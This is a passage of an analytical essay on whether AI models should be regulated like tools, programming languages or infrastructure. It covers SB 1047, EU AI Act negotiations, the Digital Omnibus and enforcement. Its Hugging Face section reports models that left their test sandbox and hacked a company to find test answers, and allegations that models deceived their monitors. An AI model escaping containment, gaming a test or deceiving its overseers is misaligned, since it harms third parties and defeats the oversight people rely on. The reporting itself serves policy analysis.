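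Ng's claim about safety is also too broad. A motor that catches fire is dangerous in any blender, and under product liability law its manufacturer may have to pay for the damage. A buyer can therefore learn something important by testing the motor alone, even though a blender with a sound motor can still be unsafe, for example if its lid comes off.

Business groups, like Ng, wanted the law to distinguish between developing AI and using it. The California Chamber of Commerce considered the bill beyond repair, and its *Artificial Intelligence* favoured prohibiting certain applications and punishing bad actors over regulating development.

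Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* gives two main reasons. The first, which resembles Ng's, is that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The second is that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

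The second reason doesn't fit well with the motor comparison. If safety were purely a property of applications, it would make little sense to worry that some small models are more dangerous than large ones. Newsom was objecting to computing cost as a measure of a model's danger, and that objection is compatible with regulating models by a better measure. He also wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

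The next year Newsom signed a second bill by Wiener, which legislators had softened after industry pushback. It requires developers of the most powerful models to notify a state office of any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. This duty falls on developers because of the models they have built. California therefore accepted the tool argument only in part, since Newsom used some of its reasoning against one set of duties for model makers but later signed a lighter set. His veto message doesn't mention tools or motors, so it isn't evidence that either comparison changed his mind.

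### Mensch's programming language

Mensch has called models both tools and languages. In October 2023 he told an audience at a conference, as Sifted reported, that Mistral's models were middleware, meaning software that other programs are built around, and "almost" a programming language. His statement the following month, which Willison reproduced, contains a fuller argument:

1. A foundation model is the engine behind some applications, and nobody can regulate an engine that has no use.
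2. Governments don't regulate C just because people can write malware in it. They ban malware and strengthen networks instead.
3. A language model is a more abstract way of programming a computer than C.
4. Nothing in the behaviour of these models justifies changing the rules.
5. So there should be no new rules for models.

The first premise is false if Mensch meant it literally, because aviation regulators certify engines separately from aircraft. Mensch could reply that regulators know what to test because everyone knows what an aircraft engine is for, while a language model might end up writing poems or screening job applicants. That makes tests for a model harder to design, but not impossible. A regulator doesn't need to know which company will build a product on a model to test whether the model gives working instructions for making a bomb.

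The third premise has a lot of truth in it. Computers execute long lists of very simple instructions. The programming language C lets a programmer write shorter, more readable code, which a program called a compiler translates into those instructions. With a language model, a person can describe the result they want in English and have the model write the C. In this respect, a model continues a long trend of making computers easier to program.

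But abstraction isn't why governments leave C unregulated, so models being more abstract doesn't settle whether to regulate them. Mensch described what governments regulate instead of C but didn't explain why regulating that is enough. Bartha's requirement of prior association is meant to expose this kind of gap.

Several features of C could fill the gap. Almost everything people write in C is harmless. Installing a C compiler doesn't teach anyone how to write malware. A C program also carries out steps that a person wrote, so the police can look for that person when the program does damage. And no company runs C as a service, so nobody could make it refuse to compile malware everywhere at once.

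Language models share the first feature. Mensch's fourth premise, about their behaviour, depends on whether they share the others.

### Know-how, control and repair

Less than two months before Mensch's statement, Mistral had released its model Mistral 7B. According to Sifted, it would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Meta's, OpenAI's and Google's models refused to do. Mensch said this was no mistake. He thought the safest approach was to build a model that could answer anything and let application developers tell it what to refuse. He accepted that companies like Mistral should give developers the means to do this, whereas a C compiler needs no such filters because it doesn't contain bomb instructions.

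The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* makes this objection to the tool argument in general. People had compared general-purpose AI to a hammer, arguing that no design can stop a hammer's owner from hitting someone. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, answered that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, building weapons or spreading pathogens. It also likened the hammer comparison to the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". Even if the slogan is true, a country can both punish murderers and restrict gun sales. Similarly, a user's guilt doesn't by itself release a model's maker from duties.

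A defender of the tool argument can answer that libraries and search engines also supply know-how. A chemistry textbook explains reactions that a bomb-maker might want to understand, but libraries don't need a licence to lend it. If supplying know-how were enough to justify regulation, governments would have to regulate encyclopedias too.

This answer defeats the simple version of the objection. The better version concerns how much a model adds to what a person could already do. A library's readers have to find the right book, understand it and notice their own mistakes. A model can fit its explanation to what the user already knows, correct the user's errors and sometimes do the work itself. The difference from a search engine may be small for a weak model, and the Future of Life Institute gave no measurements of it, but it could be large for a stronger one. The comparison with C might therefore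 be reasonable for one model and badly misleading for its successor.

Models also differ in how much control their makers keep after release. OpenAI can change how a model on its own computers behaves for every customer at once. Anyone could download Mistral 7B, and Mistral can't change or recall the copies. Mistral therefore has a better claim than OpenAI to resemble a toolmaker after release. But the maker of a downloadable model can take precautions only before releasing it. Ng's point about retraining complicates the argument for both sides, because it suggests that safeguards built into such a model may not last and that nobody can add lasting ones later.

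Critics also argue that businesses using a model can't fix problems introduced in training. The Future of Life Institute said, for example, that biased training data will make discriminatory outputs more common whatever the application's developer does. Perrigo describes an open letter in which more than 50 institutions and experts opposed exempting general-purpose AI from the Act. One signatory, Signal Foundation president Meredith Whittaker, said that an exemption would spare the companies making "extraordinarily important choices" about how the models work.

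A business that buys access to a model over the internet is in much the same position as the drinker in the ginger beer case, who had no chance to inspect the bottle. The business can try the model out but can't examine its training data.

Mensch's answer is that Mistral gives customers access to the model itself. Sifted reported his company's view that developers trust open models more because they can fully access and transform them. This access is an advantage, because a developer can train Mistral 7B further to correct a fault without asking Mistral. But the download contains the model's seven billion parameters, not the data used to train it. A developer who notices a bias may be able to reduce it, but will struggle to find out where it came from or how else the same data affected the model.

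| | Electric motor | C | Model on its maker's computers | Model anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmless uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can supply skills the user lacks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maker can change every copy after release | No | No | Yes | No |
| Buyer can find and repair faults from its making | Often | Often | Rarely | In part |

The best remaining argument for the companies, in the first row, is that rules for models affect harmless uses as well as dangerous ones. A model trained to refuse questions about explosives may also refuse a chemistry student or a mining engineer. Newsom and Ng both worried about this, and comparing models to weapons or medicines does not solve the problem.

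How much regulating a model burdens the businesses that use it depends on the duty. A requirement to treat every product built on a model as high-risk would be a heavy burden on a restaurant that only wants to read its reviews. Testing the model once before release would cost the restaurant little, and might save other customers from repeating the same tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, the European Digital SME Alliance objected on behalf of 45,000 enterprises to placing a disproportionate burden on application developers. Startups were therefore on both sides, since Mistral wanted fewer duties for model makers and many smaller firms risked inheriting any duties that model makers avoided.

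### Models that find flaws

In 2026 Mensch gave evidence against his own fourth premise when he told a French commission of inquiry that current models can orchestrate cyberattacks, detect vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* reports that he said Mistral's models, or Chinese ones, could find the same vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos.

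People have long written exploits in C, but they have had to find the vulnerabilities themselves. If a model can find them, it supplies the skill that used to limit who could attack a network.

Mensch didn't necessarily contradict himself, because his 2023 comments were about the models of that time, and Mistral 7B was small even then. The ability to find flaws also helps defenders, who need to find the same flaws to fix them. The Decoder reported that the EU was negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their most capable cybersecurity models. So Mensch could still hold that governments should punish intrusions and strengthen networks, as he recommended in 2023, but he could no longer support this by saying that nothing about the models has changed.

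### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The tool argument assumes that a person chooses each use. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and had placed them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. KQED reported that, by OpenAI's account, they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. According to KQED, the models had been told to hack but had not been told to leave the test environment.

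Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. In a later lawsuit, California alleged that about 700 AI agents had taken part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI both made and used the models, so there was no customer to blame. A defender of the tool argument can fairly say that the user should pay, as usual, and that the user here was OpenAI. But the third step of the argument, that the user knows the use and can control it, still fails. OpenAI knew what it wanted the models for and had chosen the conditions, yet the harm came from something it hadn't asked them to do.

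The language argument has a precedent. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program, written largely in C, that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had intended and disrupted a large part of the early internet. Programs had therefore escaped their makers' control long before language models existed, and in this case a court convicted the programmer while C stayed unregulated.

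Morris, however, had written the instructions that his program followed. Its speed came from a mistake in his design that other programmers could find by reading the code. Nobody at OpenAI wrote the steps that led to Hugging Face. The models worked them out while pursuing a goal, so inspecting OpenAI's instructions would not have revealed the plan. A C program's author can be blamed for what it does because a person decided what it would do, which is much less true of an agent that chooses its own methods.

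The incident also exposes a gap in rules based on use. Such rules usually start to apply when someone offers or uses a system for a listed purpose, and OpenAI was testing its models internally. California's newer law applies to developers, but it didn't require OpenAI to report the incident. KQED explained that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. SB 1047 would have placed safety duties on developers of large models before any customer used them. Nobody can know whether its safety plans would have prevented this intrusion, since engineers can overlook a weakness and so leave it out of the plan.

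On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. According to Xinhua, the state is seeking court orders to change the company's practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation of California's Unfair Competition Law.

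Bonta's case applies general laws, rather than a new legal category for AI, to the making of models. One claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices of any kind. The other is public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the complaint accuses OpenAI of having "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models" that fail to follow instructions and try to deceive the systems monitoring them. Developing and training a model could not be the wrongful act if danger came only from applications.

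OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and was working to address "misaligned model activity", meaning behaviour that doesn't match the company's instructions or goals. He didn't call the models tools, and an ordinary tool such as a hammer can't be misaligned in this sense. In 2022 OpenAI had told the EU that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, but four years later it was describing a risk from what its models did unasked.

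No court has ruled yet on Bonta's claims. If he wins, California will have held a model maker responsible, which could weaken Mensch's comparison. But it will have done so without passing new rules for models, which could lend some support to his conclusion. The suit came four months after the intrusion, so a court order to change OpenAI's practices would come too late to protect Hugging Face from what happened in July.

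## What the EU AI Act kept of the tool and language arguments

California is suing OpenAI under laws that apply to any business, whereas the European Union wrote special rules for companies that make models, after arguing for almost three years about whether it should. As the companies wanted, the AI Act treats a model as separate from the AI systems people build on it, and doesn't count a model as high-risk merely because somebody could use it to screen job applicants. But it doesn't include the exemption for models that Mensch and others had asked for.

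### A draft that took tools for granted

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) explains that the proposal relied heavily on a system's "intended purpose", an idea from EU product safety law. The intended purpose is the use that the provider states in its instructions and sales material. If that use is on the law's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, the provider has to meet safety requirements before selling the system. This works well for a program that only sorts CVs, because the provider knows what to test.

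At this stage companies hardly needed to argue that AI was a tool, because the draft already defined an AI system as software that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives", which meant a person had to set the goal. Parliament's version of June 2023 referred to "explicit or implicit objectives", and the final Act uses the same words. This later definition more easily covers a system that pursues a goal nobody wrote down.

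The draft had no obvious place for a model like GPT-3, which came out in June 2020 and had no intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick attribute this to path dependence. The Commission had chosen its approach in a White Paper of February 2020 and kept it, although the technology was already changing. They describe the later efforts to include general-purpose AI as fitting "a square peg into a round hole".

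In November 2021 Slovenia, which was then chairing the Council, the EU institution that represents national governments, proposed leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act. No later draft came as close to what the companies wanted. Under Slovenia's text, putting such a system on the market would not by itself have brought it under the Act, but anyone who gave it a purpose that the Act covered would have become its provider. For example, a supermarket that used a general text system to rank job applicants would have had to meet the safety requirements itself, while the company that trained the system would have had none to meet.

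### The Council's position of December 2022

France took over the chair in January 2022 and changed direction. A text it circulated in May would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose. That year, OpenAI and Google argued to EU officials that such systems were not high-risk in themselves.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position kept the principle of the French text, but the requirements would apply only once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them to general-purpose systems. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the Act entered into force to do so.

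Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* concluded in February 2023 that both the Council and Parliament had postponed the question, as the companies wanted. They had, but the Council had also dropped the idea that only whoever chooses how an AI model is used should have duties, and the companies never got it back into the text.

In its white paper, OpenAI had also objected to a condition about expected misuse in the exemption for providers that ruled out high-risk uses, but the Council kept the condition.

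### Parliament's Article 28b

ChatGPT's success made the question harder to postpone. In March 2023 the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Axel Voss, a member of the centre-right group, objected that this would catch many activities "that are not risky at all". He had a point, since a restaurant shouldn't need a safety assessment to have a chatbot describe its menu.

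Parliament dropped the idea within months. Its position of June 2023 defined "foundation models" as a category of models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A new Article 28b would have required their makers to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of generative models, such as the one inside ChatGPT, would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These duties would have applied whether a company sold its model alone, built it into a product or released it under an open-source licence.

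Parliament agreed with the companies that a general-purpose model isn't high-risk by itself, but still gave its maker duties. The fourth step of the tool argument supports this compromise, in which each duty falls on whoever is best able to carry it out.

Microsoft welcomed Parliament's approach as "more targeted" than the Council's, which it thought would label many low-risk systems high-risk. But in papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Microsoft asked governments to remove references to independent experts from Article 28b and to exempt models that were not on the market. Google wrote in September 2023 that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses", which would have made the rule about uses again rather than the models themselves. Both companies also opposed requiring a summary of copyrighted training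 material. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set its own wording beside each institution's draft.

In an open letter, 150 European companies warned that Parliament's text would impose "disproportionate compliance costs" and leave Europe less productive than the United States. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and adviser to Mistral, said the provisions in effect prohibited European language models. These objections are about cost and competition, and don't depend on whether a model is like a tool or a programming language.

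In October 2023 the negotiators considered a top tier of "very capable" models, with extra duties that might include outside audits. Microsoft argued that the Act should cover only that tier. Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier, and compared it to focusing on the details of a car's production instead of conducting crash tests.

Google's comparison is a good one, but it is a reason for regulators to require tests of models rather than leave them unregulated. Passengers care how a finished car behaves in a collision, not how the factory was organised. A company can test a finished model in much the same way, for example by trying to get weapon-making instructions out of it.

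### The three-country paper and the December deal

France, Germany and Italy then opposed the tiers. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that their opposition to any regulation of foundation models led Parliament's negotiators to walk out of a meeting. In November 2023 the three governments argued in a joint paper that the Act should regulate applications of AI, because the risks lay there and not in the technology.

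The governments proposed what they called "mandatory self-regulation". Each model maker would follow a code of conduct and publish a "model card", a document describing what its model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first, but the governments were willing to consider them if companies kept breaking the codes.

In the paper, the governments therefore asked for more than Mensch did when he compared models to C that month, since nobody requires the makers of C compilers to publish model cards. But they asked makers for very little beyond this documentation, which is still consistent with the tool argument. Manufacturers of power tools supply a manual because buyers need one, and buyers remain responsible for how they use the tool.

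The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. They kept binding duties for the makers of all general-purpose models and added heavier ones for the most capable. They also kept codes as a way for companies to show compliance. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force that August.

### How the final law divides the duties

The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), applies both to providers of AI systems and to anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. According to Recital 97, models are components of systems, but the law distinguishes the two to give companies legal certainty.

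Separating models from systems helped the companies because the Act's high-risk rules apply only to systems, not to models. But it also made models easier to regulate. The 2021 draft barely covered a model that nobody had yet built into a system. Once the Act defined general-purpose models, lawmakers could write duties for their developers.

Article 25 covers companies further along the supply chain. DATUREX's *Art. 25 AI Act* explains that a company counts as the new provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The supermarket would therefore become a provider if it set a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, which is much the same result as under Slovenia's proposal.

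If a supermarket turns a chatbot into a high-risk system by using it to rank job applicants, the chatbot's maker has to cooperate with the supermarket, for example by supplying information and technical access. But the maker can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. OpenAI had wanted instructions like these to free a provider from the high-risk duties, and they do free it from the duty to cooperate. This exemption applies even if the maker expects customers to ignore the instructions. It also puts the supermarket in a difficult position, because the supermarket may have no other way to find out why the chatbot ranks some applicants lower.

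Makers of general-purpose models have further duties that don't depend on anyone's use. Article 53 requires them to:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can ask for;
- give businesses that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they trained the model on.

Google, Microsoft and Meta had opposed disclosing copyrighted training material. The final Act requires a summary of all the training content, but not a list of every copyrighted work.

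The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) refer to the "particular role and responsibility" of companies that supply models to others. The EU treated a model's many uses as a reason to impose duties on its maker, although the companies had argued that a maker should not have such duties because it couldn't know every use. If many products depend on one model, the companies behind those products all need to know its limits, and the model's maker is in the best position to tell them.

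Open models get a partial exemption. If a maker publishes a model's parameters and lets anyone use, change and share it, Article 53 drops the first two duties on the list. The maker must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. This split fits what a buyer can find out, since a downloaded model comes without its training data. Open models with systemic risk don't get the exemption.

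### Why the compute threshold fits neither comparison

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". *CHAPTER V*, a guide to this part of the Act by the law firm Hannes Snellman, reproduces the explanation that these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, a model is also presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers.

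Engineers often estimate the total with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process it and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. A model the size of Mistral 7B would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, roughly fifteen times as many as Meta used. So when Mensch objected to rules for models in 2023, the model his company had released was far too small to fall under the strictest rules that negotiators agreed on a few weeks later.

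The Act can place one model above the threshold and another with the same design below it because the first was trained for ten times as long. If use alone determined risk, the law would have no reason to treat their makers differently, since neither model has an intended purpose and customers could build the same kinds of product on both. The comparison with C gives no reason either. Both models accept instructions in English, so neither is a more abstract way of programming a computer than the other, and no government asks how much work went into a compiler.

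The compute threshold makes sense only if a model can be dangerous because of its capabilities, before anyone has chosen a use for it. In explaining systemic risk, the Commission gives the example of a model that makes it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons. This is the better version of the know-how objection to the tool argument, which concerns how much a model adds to what its user could already do. Lawmakers used training compute as a rough indicator of how much a model might add.

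EU law already uses similar thresholds elsewhere. A site that stores more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals must take special precautions against major accidents, whatever its owner plans to do with them. But training compute is a less direct measure of danger than the quantity of chlorine in a tank, which is the most that could leak. Compute is an input to the model, and engineers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount, so Google could fairly call the threshold a detail of production.

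Newsom had made a similar criticism of the computing-cost test in SB 1047. The EU's version is more flexible. The Commission can place a model below the threshold in the higher class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk. The Commission must also update the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. The threshold in the official text of July 2026 is still 10^25, though models that counted as highly capable in 2024 no longer do.

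Article 55 gives companies whose models fall in the higher class duties beyond keeping documents. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists them: evaluating the model, including through adversarial testing, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against theft and intrusion. The evaluation resembles the crash test in Google's comparison, and the Act uses a detail of how a model was produced to decide whether it is required.

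Microsoft and the US government had both objected to strict requirements for independent experts, and Article 55 lets companies carry out the evaluations themselves.

### What became of each claim

| Claim | Draft clause it was aimed at | Final wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model is only a component of the product people use | The definition of an AI system | Recital 97 and Article 3 separate models from systems | Written into law |
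| A general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself | The Council's 2022 rule and Parliament's March 2023 proposal | High-risk rules cover systems, according to their purpose | Written into law |
| The law should regulate uses and not models | Article 28b | Articles 53 and 55 place duties on model makers | Rejected |
| A model is like C and needs no new rules | Article 28b | The same duties, with no exemption for models as such | Rejected |
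| Only the most capable models need rules | Article 28b | Article 55 covers only those models, but Article 53 covers all general-purpose ones | Accepted in part |
| Companies should follow codes instead of binding rules | Article 28b | Companies may use codes to show that they comply | Accepted in part |
| A maker that rules out high-risk uses should be exempt | The Council's condition about expected misuse | Article 25 frees such a maker from helping the new provider | Accepted in part |
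| Makers of open models should have fewer duties | Article 28b, which covered open models | Article 53 drops two of four duties, except for systemic risk | Accepted in part |

The tool argument succeeded in tying the high-risk label to how a model is used. Its reasoning was strongest there, because someone who decides to rank job applicants with a chatbot knows more about that decision than the company that trained the model. The argument failed on matters that only that company knows about or can control, such as the training data and the tests before release.

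The comparison of models to the programming language C had no visible effect on the law. Mensch used it to argue against any new rules for models, a conclusion lawmakers could not partly adopt. They could make concessions, for example on the high-risk label and on open models, without thinking that a model resembles a programming language.

One of Microsoft's smaller requests, an exemption for models that aren't on the market, also survived. The Act's definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it repeats the exclusion for research. The Act therefore leaves unclear how far it covers an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

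### The Code of Practice and the companies that refused it

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk.

France, Germany and Italy had wanted a different kind of code from the one the Act provides for. Under Article 55, as Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* explains, a company with a systemic-risk model may follow the code to show that it is meeting its duties. If it follows neither an approved code nor a European standard, it has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. A company that refuses to sign therefore still has the same duties but has to prove compliance another way.

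Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code and are putting it into practice.

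Mensch had told lawmakers in 2023 that nothing about language models justified new rules. By 2025 he considered the Act workable, although that July he joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in its main duties. Finding the Act workable didn't mean he now thought it was needed, but Mistral's decision to sign the EU's code of practice weakens Cédric O's prediction that rules for models would effectively ban European ones. The final duties were lighter than those in Article 28b of Parliament's version, so his prediction about that version was never properly tested.

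Many businesses retrain a model on their own data, and the Act did not specify when this makes them the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that not every modification does. Under the guidelines that accompanied the code, a business becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, if its modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A small firm that adapts a large model will rarely use that much.

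The Act therefore has two tests for when responsibility moves from one company to another. Responsibility for a system moves when someone changes its purpose, which is consistent with the tool argument, while responsibility for a model depends mainly on how much training someone has added. A business that retrained a model slightly and used it to rank job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system while the original company remained the provider of the model.

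### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package meant to simplify the rules. The package entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments did not change Articles 51, 53 or 55. Law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) also finds the main duties for general-purpose models generally unchanged.

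The largest change was a delay to the rules on high-risk uses, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 to systems for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The delay covers Article 25, so the supermarket in the example won't become a provider under it until December 2027.

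The duties for model makers had applied since August 2025. The companies had lobbied the EU to regulate uses and leave models alone, but because of the delay, it will enforce its rules on models for at least sixteen months before most of its rules on high-risk uses apply. Nobody planned this as an answer to the tool argument. Standards for many different uses have taken longer to write than a code for a few dozen model makers, a practical advantage of regulating models that was largely absent from the earlier debate.

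The Omnibus also strengthened suppliers' duties to help their customers. When someone turns a general system into a high-risk one, the original provider's duty to cooperate now expressly includes, where relevant, telling the new provider about known limitations and ways the system fails. A separate rule requires suppliers to high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and access they will provide, and it now lists AI models among the things supplied. Companies that break either rule can be fined. The original provider can still avoid the duty to cooperate by ruling out high-risk uses in advance.

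A new ban goes further against the tool argument by requiring providers to have reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse. The maker of a hammer has no comparable duty. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus prohibits AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A user breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose. A provider breaks it by selling a system meant for that purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and whose design, training or capabilities make such material a reasonably foreseeable result.

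The ban applies to systems, not to models by themselves, but the safeguards lawmakers listed include cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse. Lawmakers also considered how much control a company keeps over its system. A provider that runs its system through a website might have to monitor for misuse and respond to it, while the rules for corrective measures allow for the different position of someone who has released an open-source system. Ng had argued that no builder could rule out misuse. The ban doesn't require providers to rule it out, since safeguards can be enough if they sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such images.

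Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office now also generally supervises both the model and the system built on it when the same company makes both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities still supervise some areas, including law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A company can still point to the legal difference between its chatbot and the model inside it, but usually to a single regulator.

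### The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model makers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce risks, and ask a company to withdraw a model from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Makers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

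A regulator of tools would rarely need these powers. A hammer doesn't need evaluation by government experts, and nobody can recall a programming language. A downloadable model is almost as hard to recall, so the power to withdraw a model is most useful against companies that run their models on their own machines.

The Commission has also opened a channel for businesses that build on a model to report its maker for breaking the rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In 2023 many smaller firms feared they would inherit any duties that model makers avoided. They can now use this channel if a supplier withholds information they need.

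It is less certain whether the AI Office can use its powers well. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus requires adequate resources for the office but doesn't set a number.

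The Hugging Face intrusion happened just before the powers took effect. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to be more active. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents, but that duty is of limited use if a company and the regulator disagree about whether it covers internal tests.

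The Commission prefers to talk to companies first and use its formal powers if that fails. By early September it had sent its first formal requests for information. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported more than 30 recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests didn't go to every provider because the Commission had already held close discussions with some. The Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, which concern how companies make and protect their models, regardless of how customers use them.

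## The model as infrastructure

AI companies compare a model to a tool or a programming language to seek fewer legal obligations, but when they compare AI to infrastructure, they usually want help from governments, such as quicker permits, more electricity, public money or one set of national rules. They use "infrastructure" for three different things, though, and a good reason to help one may not apply to another.

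### Three meanings of the word

The broadest claim is that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that changes almost every part of the economy. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "the electricity of our age" (Fortune, *Microsoft president says AI is ‘the electricity of our age’*, 2025). He made the full argument to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, contrasting electricity with single-purpose tools like a smoke detector or a lawn mower (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*). Smith argued that the countries that gain most from such a technology are those that adopt it most widely, which aren't always the ones that invented it.

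This is a fair reason for governments to train workers and pay for research, but not to treat a model as a utility. Smith's other examples of general-purpose technologies were iron working, machine tools, and computer chips and software, and governments don't regulate any of those as utilities. They regulate electricity as a utility because households need it and can usually get it through only one set of wires.

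A second claim is that AI needs physical infrastructure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his testimony for the same hearing that "infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it" (Altman, 2025). This is barely a comparison, because data centres do need land, power lines and cooling. Michael Intrator, the head of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, cited an estimate that data centres used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and could use up to 12 percent by 2028. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for these buildings, combined the two claims at a trade fair that month. He said that AI was now infrastructure, like the internet and electricity, and that it needed factories.

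The third claim is about models themselves. At an infrastructure summit held by the investment company BlackRock in March 2026, Altman expected intelligence to become "a utility like electricity or water" that people buy from OpenAI "on a meter" (Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). Altman also said that companies like OpenAI were moving into "a sort of critical infrastructure role", in which governments need to be able to depend on them.

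Smith's testimony separated the last two claims by describing a "tech stack" with data centres, chips and power in an infrastructure layer, models in a platform layer above it, and products such as ChatGPT on top. A model can still be infrastructure for whoever builds on it, just as a telephone network is infrastructure even though it runs on electricity. But a company can't establish that its model is a utility by showing that its data centres need power.

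### What the companies asked for

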